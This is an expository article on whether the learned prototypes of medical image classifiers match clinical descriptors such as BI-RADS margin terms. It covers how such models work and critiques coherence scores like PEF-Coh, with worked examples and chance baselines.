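# Testing whether a medical image classifier's learned prototypes match clinical descriptors, and what such tests show about faithfulness

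## How prototype classifiers work and what a match with a clinical descriptor could mean

A prototype classifier is a neural network that classifies an image by measuring how closely parts of it resemble prototypes, which are patterns learned from training images. Researchers have built such classifiers for mammograms, chest X-rays, MRI scans and tissue slides, mainly because each diagnosis comes with an explanation. For example, the explanation may be that a region of the new scan resembles a region of an earlier scan from a patient with cancer.

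Resemblance alone doesn't tell the doctor what the two regions have in common. Medicine has standard terms for visible features, called clinical descriptors, and a field's standard set of descriptors is its lexicon. For example, a radiologist who sees lines radiating from a breast mass writes "spiculated margin". Researchers therefore test whether a network's prototypes correspond to descriptors in the lexicon, a property known as concept alignment. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network's output depends on. If a prototype appears to match "spiculated margin", it might or might not be faithful to tell the doctor that the network classed the mass as malignant because of its spiculated margin, depending on what the network computes.

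### ProtoPNet, from image to class score

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), the design that most later work builds on. They used it to distinguish 200 bird species and 196 car models. The same method applies to a hypothetical mammogram classifier with two classes, malignant and benign, in which a researcher has named one prototype "spiculated margin".

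A convolutional neural network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. For bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Chen and colleagues obtained a 7 by 7 grid of 49 cells, each holding 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a region of the image, but its numbers can carry information from pixels well outside that region because every layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer below.

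A prototype is a vector of the same length as the vector in a cell. The network measures the squared distance between the prototype $p_j$ and the vector $z_u$ in every cell $u$, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps the largest. That largest value is the prototype score:

$$s_j(x)=\max_{u}\ \log\frac{\lVert z_u-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z_u-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is near 0 for a distant cell and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an exact match. Because the score is the maximum over cells, only the most similar cell counts, so a mass with spicules all the way round can receive the same score as one with a single convincing stretch of them.

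A linear layer then turns the prototype scores into class scores. For class $k$ the score is

$$\ell_k(x)=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,s_j(x)$$

and a softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities. Each prototype belongs to one class. At the start of training its weight is 1 towards its own class and −0.5 towards every other class.

Suppose the mammogram classifier has only two prototypes, "spiculated margin" for the malignant class and "circumscribed margin" (a sharply defined edge) for the benign class. The calculation below is for one image and uses invented distances, $\epsilon=0.0001$ and the starting weights.

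| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest cell | Prototype score | Adds to malignant | Adds to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin | 0.05 | 3.04 | +3.04 | −1.52 |
| Circumscribed margin | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.55 | +1.10 |
| Class score | | | 2.49 | −0.42 |

The softmax gives the malignant class a probability of 95%. The scores are realistic in size. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

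Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its convolutional layers and its prototypes together, to minimise the classification error plus two further terms:

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in P_{y_i}}\min_u\lVert z_u-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_u\lVert z_u-p_j\rVert^2$$

where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes belonging to the class of training image $i$. The cluster term (Clst) pulls some cell of each image towards a prototype of the right class, and the separation term (Sep) pushes all cells away from prototypes of the wrong classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of its class, so that every prototype now corresponds to a real piece of a real image. Chen and colleagues proved that if this replacement moves the prototypes only a little, it leaves confident correct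 predictions unchanged. The third stage retunes the linear layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero. If they reach zero in the worked example, the malignant probability falls to 87%.

To show a prototype to a user, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the training image and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. Later evaluations usually display the ten or so highest-scoring patches from different images.

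This procedure uses no clinical descriptors, only a label of "malignant" or "benign" for each image. The separation term rewards any pattern that appears in malignant images but not in benign ones, which could be spicules, a dense centre, or a marker that one hospital places on its cancer cases. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest patches come from a mixture of classes usually correspond to background, and their method prunes these automatically. It cannot prune a background pattern that occurs in only one class, because such a pattern meets the training criterion for a good prototype. A person or another model adds the name "spiculated margin" after training, by inspecting the patches.

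Relying on one best-matching cell also suits some findings better than others. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet on chest X-rays that could carry several diagnoses at once, and it performed at about chance level. One reason they suggest is that an enlarged heart shows in the proportions of the whole chest, which no single cell captures. A spiculated margin is local, so it suits this approach relatively well.

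### How PIP-Net differs

The other design that recurs in medical studies is PIP-Net, the Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, motivate it with a toy problem. Cartoon images belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to the other if they contain neither. ProtoPNet's training pulls images of one class towards the same prototypes, so it can produce a single prototype that responds to either a sun or a dog. The classifier would be accurate, but a person looking at the patches would not know what to call the prototype.

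PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. The convolutional network outputs a grid in which every cell holds $D$ numbers, and each of the $D$ positions, or channels, serves as one prototype. (One common version has 768.) A softmax across the channels makes the numbers in each cell sum to 1, so that $z_{u,d}$ reads as the probability that cell $u$ shows prototype $d$. The prototype score is again the maximum over the grid, and the class score is again a weighted sum:

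$$s_d(x)=\max_u z_{u,d},\qquad \ell_k(x)=\sum_d w_{k,d}\,s_d(x),\qquad w_{k,d}\ge 0$$

Prototype scores lie between 0 and 1, and weights are never negative. If "spiculated margin" has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 5 towards malignant, it adds 4.5 points to the malignant score. A circumscribed margin can add points to benign but cannot subtract any from malignant. When no relevant prototype is present, all class scores stay near zero, which Nauta and colleagues treat as abstention.

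Training begins without class labels. The network receives two versions of the same image, altered in ways a human would consider unimportant, and a loss term encourages it to assign the same prototype to the same patch in both. A second term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, which prevents the network from using one prototype for everything. The network then learns the diagnosis, with a training objective that also drives most class weights to exactly zero. In experiments by Nauta and colleagues on birds, cars and pets, over 99% of the weights ended at zero.

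That sparsity makes it easier to trace which prototypes produce a class score. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that every ProtoPNet prototype slightly influences every class, whereas in PIP-Net the few prototypes with a non-zero weight for a class determine its score exactly. The paper also notes that, because of the softmax, a prototype that scores 0.9 in a cell leaves at most 0.1 for all the others there. This may be a problem for clinical images. The edge of a breast mass can be spiculated and belong to an irregular, high-density mass, but a single cell cannot score highly on three separate prototypes for those properties.

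### The descriptors on the other side of the match

For breast imaging the lexicon is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). A mass receives one term for its shape, one for its margin and one for its density. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists four shapes (oval, lobulated, round, irregular) and four densities (fat-containing, low, equal, high). The margin terms have these definitions:

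- circumscribed: at least 75% of the margin is sharply demarcated
- obscured: neighbouring tissue hides 25% or more of the margin, and the visible part is circumscribed
- indistinct: all or some of the margin has no clear boundary with the surrounding tissue
- spiculated: lines radiate from the mass

After describing the findings, the radiologist separately assigns an assessment category from 1 (negative) to 5 (at least a 95% likelihood of cancer), with a further category for cancers already proven by biopsy. A prototype could track this assessment by responding to a general look of malignancy, without tracking any one descriptor.

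Lexicons also change. In its November 2025 revision, ACR (2025) removed "microlobulated" from the margin terms, reclassified such margins as "indistinct", and brought back "lobulated" as a shape. A prototype that perfectly matched "microlobulated margin" under the 2013 edition now matches only part of a broader category, even though the network has not changed. The revision kept "spiculated", which is one reason it is a convenient example.

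Dermatologists who examine moles through a dermoscope, a magnifier that reveals structures below the skin surface, have several comparable schemes. One is the seven-point checklist of 1998. According to dermoscopedia's *The seven-point checklist & melanoma incognito*, its developers based it on 342 lesions, 117 of them melanomas. Features with an odds ratio for melanoma above 5 became major criteria, worth 2 points each: atypical network, blue-white veil and atypical vascular pattern. Four weaker features became minor criteria, worth 1 point each: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches and regression structures. A total of 3 or more marks the lesion as suspicious. One melanoma shown on the page scores 4, with an atypical network (2), blotches (1) and an area of regression (1).

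The threshold for recommending removal is a choice, and lowering it flags more harmless moles as well as more melanomas. *Seven-point checklist of dermoscopy revisited* (Argenziano, 2011) compared the standard threshold with a lower one, using the judgements of eight dermatologists. The lower threshold raised the share of melanomas recommended for removal from 77.9% to 87.8%, but reduced the share of harmless, monitored moles not recommended for removal from 85.6% to 74.5%.

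The checklist is very similar in form to PIP-Net, since both give each feature a non-negative weight and add up the weighted features. Their inputs come from different sources. A dermatologist enters "atypical network" after judging that the lesion has one, whereas PIP-Net uses the score of a channel, such as channel 412. An alignment test is meant to determine whether that channel corresponds to "atypical network".

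### Models that start from the words

Some classifiers have named features from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a set of named concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as $\hat y=f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to concept scores and $f$ maps the concept scores to the output. In their medical example, the model grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed for each image, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A user can overwrite a concept score, such as by setting "bone spur" to absent, and see how the predicted grade changes.

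*Birds look like cars* (2025) uses one notation for prototype networks and concept bottleneck models, since both reduce the image to a short vector of interpretable scores and classify from that vector. In a bottleneck model, each unit is trained to predict a concept named in advance, whereas a prototype network learns its units first and people look for names afterward. Naming the concepts in advance does not settle what the units respond to, though. Koh and colleagues estimate how well predicted concepts align with true ones by measuring accuracy on held-out images, but they caution that if those images contain the same misleading correlations as the training images, a model that has learned the correlations will still score well.

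Expert concept labels are expensive, so researchers can instead label prototypes with a vision-language model, which relates images to text. CLIP-type models have one network for images and one for text, trained to place an image and its caption close together in a shared vector space. The similarity between image vector $v$ and text vector $t$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them, $v\cdot t/(\lVert v\rVert\lVert t\rVert)$. A researcher can compare a prototype's patches with the phrase "a mass with a spiculated margin" and with rival phrases, then assign the phrase that scores highest. That phrase is a surrogate label, produced by a model in place of an expert.

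### Four claims behind one name

Suppose a radiologist or a CLIP-type model names a prototype "spiculated margin" based on its top patches. The name could mean at least four things, which require different tests.

The most modest meaning of a match is that the prototype responds at the lesion. An expert marks the mass as a region of interest (ROI), and the prototype's best-matching cell falls inside it. This rules out prototypes that respond to, for example, the edge of the film or a letter that a technician placed beside the breast. It does not show which property of the mass matters, since a spiculated margin and a high-density centre can both sit in the marked region.

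A prototype is consistent if its highest-scoring patches share the descriptor. If nine of its top ten patches show spiculated masses, its purity is 90%. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) require consistency before a prototype can be named. They argue that if a prototype responds to both masses and calcifications, nobody can know which to call it. The sun-and-dog prototype can't be named for the same reason. Correct location and consistency don't guarantee each other. A prototype may always respond inside lesions, but to lesions of every sort, or it may respond very consistently to a letter "L" rather than a lesion.

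A prototype can pass on both counts and still respond to something other than spicules. It is selective only if it responds to the named feature and not to others that tend to accompany it. A rectangle around a spiculated margin also contains the rest of the mass edge, some of the mass's interior and some surrounding tissue. If most spiculated masses in the training set are dense and irregular, patches that match in spiculation will usually also match in density and irregular shape. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype models, lists this among the field's open problems, noting that a high similarity does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it, and that rectangular patches usually contain several visual concepts. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020)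 is an early attempt to measure how much each of these characteristics contributes.

Skin lesions raise the same difficulty. *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which 42% of lesions with an atypical network also had irregular pigmentation, and 31% of lesions with irregular pigmentation had an atypical network. Some single descriptors also combine several features. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network by variation in the colour, thickness and spacing of its lines, together with asymmetry and a grey colour. A prototype that responded only to grey might still collect a very pure set of patches.

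The last claim is that the diagnosis depends on the named feature through this prototype. In the worked example, this could be tested with an editing tool that smooths away the spicules and leaves the rest of the mammogram unchanged. If the "spiculated margin" score drops from 3.04 to 0.50 and the other prototype's score does not change, the malignant probability falls from 95% to 29%, which means the network was relying on the spicules. If the score drops only to 2.90, the probability falls to 94%, and the network was relying on something else in the same patch. Either result is possible even when the prototype's location and purity are perfect.

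Switching off a prototype does not test the effect of the clinical feature it is named after. In the example, setting the prototype's score to zero lowers the malignant probability to 16%, but it would do so whatever the prototype responds to, because the weights act only on the score. Chen and colleagues say that their network's explanations are "actually used during classification". This is true of the scores by design, but it may not be true of the words used to describe the prototypes. Koh and colleagues draw a related distinction for bottleneck models. Overwriting a concept score tests the effect of the model's prediction of a bone spur, not the effect of the bone spur itself.

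The explanation "malignant because of the spiculated margin" is faithful only if the prototype is selective for spiculated margins and the classifier uses it in the diagnosis. If the prototype is used but not selective, spicules affect the diagnosis through it, but density does too, perhaps far more, and the explanation would present a minor cause as the whole cause. A selective prototype could be correctly named and still have little effect on the diagnosis, because its weight might be near zero or its score might be small next to those of the many other prototypes in a full-sized network.

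Location and consistency are still useful for checking a prototype's name. A prototype selective for spicules would respond at masses, and its top patches would mostly show spiculated ones, provided the dataset contained enough of them and the experts had marked them properly. A clear failure on either count is therefore decent evidence that the name is wrong, but success is much weaker evidence that it is right, because a prototype for density or irregular shape could do equally well. Wienholt and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation method that correctly outlines a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) is still a poor one if the real reason for the classification lies elsewhere in the image.

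An explanation can be faithful even when the classifier's reasoning is medically unsound. Wienholt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network detected pneumonia partly from the "L" and "R" markers on the film. In one of their own examples, a wrong diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) seems to have come from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the dataset but are not evidence of the disease. A prototype named "chest tube" could be entirely faithful while matching no descriptor of disease, and it would show the doctor why to distrust the result.

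## Scoring prototypes against lesion annotations and a radiology lexicon

In some datasets, experts have outlined each lesion and described it in lexicon terms. With those annotations, a researcher can score the location and consistency of every prototype by computer, without asking a radiologist to look at the patches. Pathak and colleagues designed a set of such scores, called the Prototype Evaluation Framework for Coherence (PEF-Coh), and tried them on mammograms.

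Coherence here means agreement with domain knowledge. The term comes from Co-12, a list of twelve qualities an explanation should have. Faithfulness is a separate item on that list, called "correctness" in *Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023). PEF-Coh covers only coherence and one item about explanation size, so a model could score well on every PEF-Coh measure without anyone having tested what its diagnoses depend on.

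*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) leaves coherence out of its proposed benchmark for prototype explanations, on the grounds that assessing it requires user studies. In one such study, for *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated each prototype from one to five. PEF-Coh uses existing annotations instead of a radiologist's ratings. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it can check only what the annotations record.

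### From annotations to scores

Pathak and colleagues used CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of 3,103 mammograms from 1,566 patients. Its labels separate masses from calcifications (small calcium deposits). Masses are also labeled by shape and margin, and calcifications by morphology and distribution. Each full combination of labels, such as "mass, oval, circumscribed", is one category. The dataset has 132 categories, 70 for masses and 62 for calcifications.

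The study tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++. BRAIxProtoPNet++ extends ProtoPNet with a second network that examines the whole image, and it takes each prototype from a different training image. Each model learned only from "benign" and "malignant" labels, in three training runs with different random seeds. The models ranked a malignant image above a benign one 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for three networks without prototypes. Poor prototype scores therefore can't be explained by the models classifying much worse than networks without prototypes.

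To score a prototype, the researchers take the ten training images that score highest for it. Each image is 1536 by 768 pixels, and they draw a 130 by 130 pixel patch at the location that best matches the prototype. If the patch contains the centre of an ROI, they assign it that ROI's descriptors. Otherwise, they count it as a miss.

A prototype is relevant if at least one of its ten patches contains an ROI centre. Its purity is the number of patches with its most common descriptor, divided by ten. Let $G$ be the number of prototypes with a non-zero weight in the classifier, $R$ the set of relevant prototypes, $C$ the set of different categories assigned to them, and $T$ the 132 categories available. Four of the scores are then

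$$\text{relevance}=\frac{|R|}{G},\qquad \text{specialization}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}\text{purity}_p$$

$$\text{uniqueness}=\frac{|C|}{|R|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|C|}{T}$$

Specialization is average purity, which Pathak and colleagues report separately for each kind of descriptor. Uniqueness is low when many prototypes represent the same category, and coverage is low when the model has no prototype for most categories.

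The two remaining scores bring in the classifier's weights and the test images:

$$\text{class-specificity}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}a_p,\qquad \text{localization}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\text{area}(\text{ROI}_t\cap \text{patch}_t)}{\text{area}(\text{ROI}_t\cup \text{patch}_t)}$$

$a_p$ is 1 if the prototype's largest weight goes to the class in which its category is most common, and 0 otherwise. The fraction in the localization formula is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 if the patch and the ROI coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. $N$ is the number of test images.

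Suppose that four of a prototype's ten patches cover masses, two cover calcifications and four miss every lesion. The prototype counts as relevant because at least one patch hits a lesion. Its most common label is "mass", on four of the ten patches, so its purity is 0.4. Dividing by only the six patches that hit a lesion would give 0.67 and hide the misses. Suppose also that two of the four masses are spiculated, one is circumscribed and one is obscured. The purity for margins is then only 0.2. "Spiculated" is the most common margin term, so it becomes the prototype's margin label even though eight of the ten patches show something else.

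The rule about ROI centres works poorly for some descriptors, such as spiculation, which appears at the edge of a mass. If a mass is twice as wide as the patch, a patch centred on its spiculated edge doesn't reach the middle and counts as a miss. A patch in the middle of the mass shows only the interior, but it counts as a hit and is labelled "spiculated". A good margin prototype could therefore lose purity on large masses.

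### What the three models scored

The table gives averages over the three runs, with standard deviations where they matter most.

| Score | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with non-zero weight | 400 | 400 | 90 ± 83 |
| Relevance | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| Purity, mass or calcification | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Purity, mass shape | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
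| Purity, mass margin | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Purity, calcification morphology | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Purity, calcification distribution | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Uniqueness | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Class-specificity | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| IoU, top prototype | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| IoU, top ten prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

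Around two thirds of the prototypes that carry weight never landed on the centre of a lesion in their ten best images. Some showed normal tissue, the chest muscle at the edge of the film, or the black background. Pathak and colleagues expected some such prototypes but thought they should have low weights, because what they show usually contributes little to a diagnosis.

The purity averages also exclude these prototypes, since they cover only relevant ones. If we count the excluded prototypes as having zero purity, multiplying relevance by purity gives a rough average for the whole model. For telling masses from calcifications, this average is about 0.13 for ProtoPNet, 0.07 for BRAIxProtoPNet++ and 0.09 for PIP-Net.

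Even among the relevant prototypes, margin purity averages 0.33 to 0.38, which means that fewer than four patches in ten share the most common margin term. That is far too few for a radiologist to name the prototype with confidence. Pathak and colleagues describe one prototype whose patches mostly show irregular, spiculated masses but also include calcifications of two different forms. A few individual prototypes may be much purer than the average.

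For BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net, purity is higher for mass margins than for the simpler distinction between masses and calcifications. This can't happen for a single prototype scored out of ten, because every patch with a spiculated mass is also a patch with a mass. The averages for the two levels must cover different prototypes or use different denominators, perhaps because the margin average leaves out prototypes that never hit a mass. It would therefore be a mistake to read a column of the table as tracking the same prototypes at finer and finer detail.

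In one run, PIP-Net had 48 prototypes with non-zero weight. Of these, 16 were relevant and covered 10 different categories, giving a uniqueness of 0.63 and a coverage of 0.08. In one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of 400 prototypes were relevant and covered 33 different categories, giving a uniqueness of 0.24 and a coverage of 0.25. PIP-Net's prototypes repeat categories less often, largely because there are fewer of them, and for the same reason they can't cover many categories.

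*Diverse by Design* (2026) defines a single score for this trade-off, the harmonic mean of the share of prototypes that match an annotated part and the share of parts that a prototype matches. Using relevance and coverage as these shares gives 0.12 for the PIP-Net run and 0.29 for the BRAIxProtoPNet++ run, the reverse of their order on uniqueness.

Class-specificity is the only one of these scores that checks a prototype's category against the classifier's weights. With two classes, assigning categories at random to a set of prototypes split evenly between benign and malignant would give 0.50 on average. ProtoPNet scores 0.52, which is hardly different. PIP-Net's higher score of 0.65 suggests that its weights often match the usual meaning of the assigned category. The score checks only medical plausibility, so a prototype that responds to dense tissue but is labelled "spiculated" would still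 pass if it had a positive weight towards malignant.

### How often random patches would count as relevant

A relevance of 0.28 to 0.36 should be compared with the chance baseline, the score of prototypes that have learned nothing about lesions, because one hit in ten tries is enough to count. The calculation here is an illustration, not a result from Pathak and colleagues. It assumes that each image has one ROI and that a random prototype's ten patches fall independently and uniformly over the image, ignoring border effects.

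A patch covers $130\times130=16{,}900$ of the $1536\times768=1{,}179{,}648$ pixels, a fraction $a=0.014$. The chance that at least one of ten patches contains a given point is

$$1-(1-a)^{10}\approx 0.13$$

But much of a mammogram is black background. If the breast fills half the image and the patches fall only on the breast, $a$ doubles to 0.029 and the chance rises to about 0.25. PIP-Net's relevance of 0.28 ± 0.05 and BRAIxProtoPNet++'s 0.30 ± 0.07 are not clearly above that. ProtoPNet's 0.36 is higher, but its standard deviation over three runs is 0.23, so it is hard to conclude anything from it.

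The assumptions are rough, since some mammograms have more than one lesion. *On the classification of simple and complex biological images using Krawtchouk moments* reports 3,568 lesion crops in the dataset, or about 1.15 per mammogram. If each crop is a separate lesion, the two estimates rise to about 15% and 28%.

Assuming independence is a bigger problem, because the ten patches of a real prototype resemble one another and so tend to come from similar places. A prototype for chest muscle will nearly always miss, and one for dense tissue in the middle of the breast may hit often without responding to lesions themselves. A better baseline would keep the prototype's patches and swap the ROI positions between images, or run the whole procedure on an untrained network.

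The purity figures suggest that the models learned something about where lesions are, even though relevance may be close to chance. Under the same assumptions, a random prototype that counted as relevant would usually have exactly one hit, and so a purity of about 0.1. The measured averages for masses and calcifications are higher, at 0.22 to 0.37. The whole-model averages of 0.07 to 0.13 also exceed the 0.014 to 0.029 expected of random patches. A minority of prototypes seem to hit lesions repeatedly, and the one-hit rule seems to mix them with prototypes that hit a lesion once by accident. Requiring three hits would separate them better, since only about 1 random prototype in 400 would pass, even with the patches confined to the breast.

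The same accidents can inflate coverage. Of 400 random prototypes, between 50 and 100 would count as relevant, and each would get its category from one or two patches. If 20 different categories were represented, coverage would be 0.15, higher than ProtoPNet's.

Purity should also be compared with the purity of ten masses drawn at random from the dataset. If, hypothetically, 30% of all the masses had the most common margin term, a prototype that always matched masses, regardless of their margins, would have an expected margin purity of at least 0.3. The expected value would be somewhat higher because purity is calculated using whichever term is most common among the patches being scored. We therefore can't tell from margin purities of 0.33 to 0.38 alone whether the prototypes distinguish margins at all.

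### Overlap with expert outlines

The localization score averages overlap across all test images, so the one-hit rule doesn't apply. The most influential prototype in each image had an average IoU of 0.04 to 0.07. Counting all active prototypes raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.28. It was highest for BRAIxProtoPNet++, which has hundreds of prototypes that can cover different parts of the breast.

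A low IoU can result from patch size as well as from poor localization. A 130 by 130 pixel patch that fully contains a 50 by 50 lesion has an IoU of 0.15. If the lesion is 300 by 300, a patch entirely inside it has an IoU of 0.19. The average IoU also doesn't show whether the model located all lesions roughly or only a few precisely.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), researchers at Eindhoven compared prototypes with boxes drawn by physicians on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. They report an average IoU of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Since IoU can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average implies that many regions barely overlapped a box while others overlapped it well. The researchers conclude that the prototypes correspond visually to clinically relevant regions, which seems fair for some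 prototypes but too generous as a general description. They also tried to link the polyp prototypes to textual descriptions, but locating a polyp evidently didn't determine which words should describe the prototype. They list this linking, along with spatial accuracy, among the remaining problems.

Overlap scores also have a chance baseline, because many findings appear in predictable places. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this baseline for heatmaps, which colour the image regions to which a method attributes the diagnosis. Qiu kept the size of each predicted box and changed only its position, by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met a lenient overlap threshold every time. Two standard heatmap methods beat the best of these controls on only two to four of the seven other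 findings. Radiologists' own outlines, tested on another dataset, beat it on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so the control can be beaten. The same control could also be applied to prototypes, and would make their IoU figures much easier to interpret. Simpler measures need it too, such as the test in *GRAPE* (2026) of whether a prototype's strongest response falls inside the expert's box.

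Qiu's paper also shows that an explanation can overlap better with experts' boxes while reflecting the classifier's reasons less faithfully. Its proposed method multiplies the classifier's heatmap by a map from a separate network, which marks patches that look unusual for their position in the chest. The classifier never uses that second map. The combined map overlapped better with the experts' boxes than the standard heatmaps did in most comparisons on the main dataset. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu checked them against how covering parts of the image changed the classifier's output.

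Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025), in *PiPViT*, trained six prototype models to tell retinal scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, from normal scans. All six classified almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99 or higher. The researchers then drew boxes around the places where each model's main drusen prototype responded, tried many box sizes, and compared the boxes with 1,132 expert boxes on 105 scans. They scored the match by average precision, which would be 1 for a prototype that found every deposit without a false alarm.

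| Model | Classification AUC | Average precision for drusen |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.272 |
| PiPViT | 0.99 | 0.227 |
| ProtoPShare | 1.00 | 0.158 |
| ProtoTree | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| PIP-Net | 0.994 | 0.023 |
| ProtoPFormer | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a prototype will match the experts' boxes. PIP-Net may still use drusen despite its low average precision. Its prototype score depends on the single best location, so finding one deposit is enough to classify the scan, whereas average precision penalizes every deposit it fails to mark. Oghbaie and colleagues give roughly this explanation, saying that its responses were too fine-grained to capture the extent of the lesions. ProtoPFormer, by contrast, highlighted irrelevant regions. It may have relied on something else in the scan, or its maps may not show properly where its information came from.

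In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) retrained five prototype designs to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina. They counted a prototype as responsive to lesions if it responded at least three times as densely inside experts' lesion outlines as in clean retina, which served as the baseline. By that standard, 12.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 6.7% of PIP-Net's and none of a third design's responded to lesions.

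The prototypes may have scored low partly because the models hadn't learned the task well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is chance agreement, PIP-Net reached 0.38 and ProtoPNet 0.61, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues also trained each design only once. When they added supervision derived from the severity grades, the share of responsive prototypes rose to between 55% and 82%, so low scores are not inherent in prototype classifiers.

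The same paper shows how much a localization score depends on the way experts draw their outlines. Zhang and colleagues widened the experts' outlines of microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, by 12 pixels and rescored their model's unchanged responses. On one dataset the score fell from 0.85 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Annotators differ by comparable amounts in practice. The typical outlined microaneurysm covered 12 square pixels in one dataset and 78 in another, in images of the same width. Qiu found a similar gap between two groups of radiologists outlining the same chest findings. One group's typical outline had about two thirds the area of the other's. A difference of a few hundredths in IoU between models tested on different datasets therefore means very little.

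### Several descriptors in one place

If measured against suitable baselines, high overlap would be evidence that a prototype has the right location, and high purity would be evidence that it is consistent. Neither score measures whether the prototype responds to one descriptor rather than another, because all of a lesion's descriptors apply to the same patch.

Researchers developed many of these methods on bird photographs, where location helps to show which part a prototype responds to, because a beak and a wing are in different places. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) evaluate prototypes on 11,788 bird images with marked part locations. But an ROI outline can't separate the shape of a breast mass from its margin, because both occupy the same place. Wienholt and colleagues describe a related difficulty in chest X-rays, where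 one region can support two diagnoses, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

Suppose a dataset has 100 masses, 40 of them irregular. Of the irregular masses, 32 are spiculated, compared with 8 of the other 60. A prototype that responds only to irregular shape will draw its top ten patches from the irregular masses, and about eight of them will be spiculated. Its purity for "spiculated margin" will be around 0.8, more than twice the margin averages in the table, even though it does not respond to spicules. Its purity for "irregular shape" will be 1.0, which might alert a careful researcher. If all the irregular masses were spiculated, both purities would be 1.0, and the patches would not show which descriptor was the right one.

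PEF-Coh treats "mass, irregular, spiculated" as one category when it calculates uniqueness and coverage, which partly avoids the need to choose between the names. That makes sense for counting the kinds of lesion a model has learned, but it doesn't identify which part of the combination the network relies on.

According to *Deep BI-RADS Network for Improved Cancer Detection from Mammograms* (2024), a mass can carry a double label, such as "circumscribed-obscured" for its margin or "round-oval" for its shape. Double labels probably help explain how a few shape and margin terms produce 70 mass categories. If the scoring treats a double label as a separate category, a prototype with five "circumscribed" patches and five "circumscribed-obscured" patches has a purity of 0.5, even though "circumscribed" applies to all ten.

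There is some direct evidence that a model can respond to the right location but get the descriptor wrong. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested IAIA-BL, a prototype model that also learned from detailed expert annotations, on mammograms from two outside sources. The model classified mass margins less well there but still responded to the relevant parts of the lesions, so a test of location alone would have missed the decline.

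A researcher could use the annotations to separate descriptors better than PEF-Coh does. In the example of 100 masses, they could compare prototype scores for the 32 irregular masses with spicules and the 8 without. The scores should be similar if the prototype responds only to shape, and differ if it responds to spicules. This uses all the annotated images instead of the ten best matches, and it holds the competing descriptor, irregular shape, fixed.

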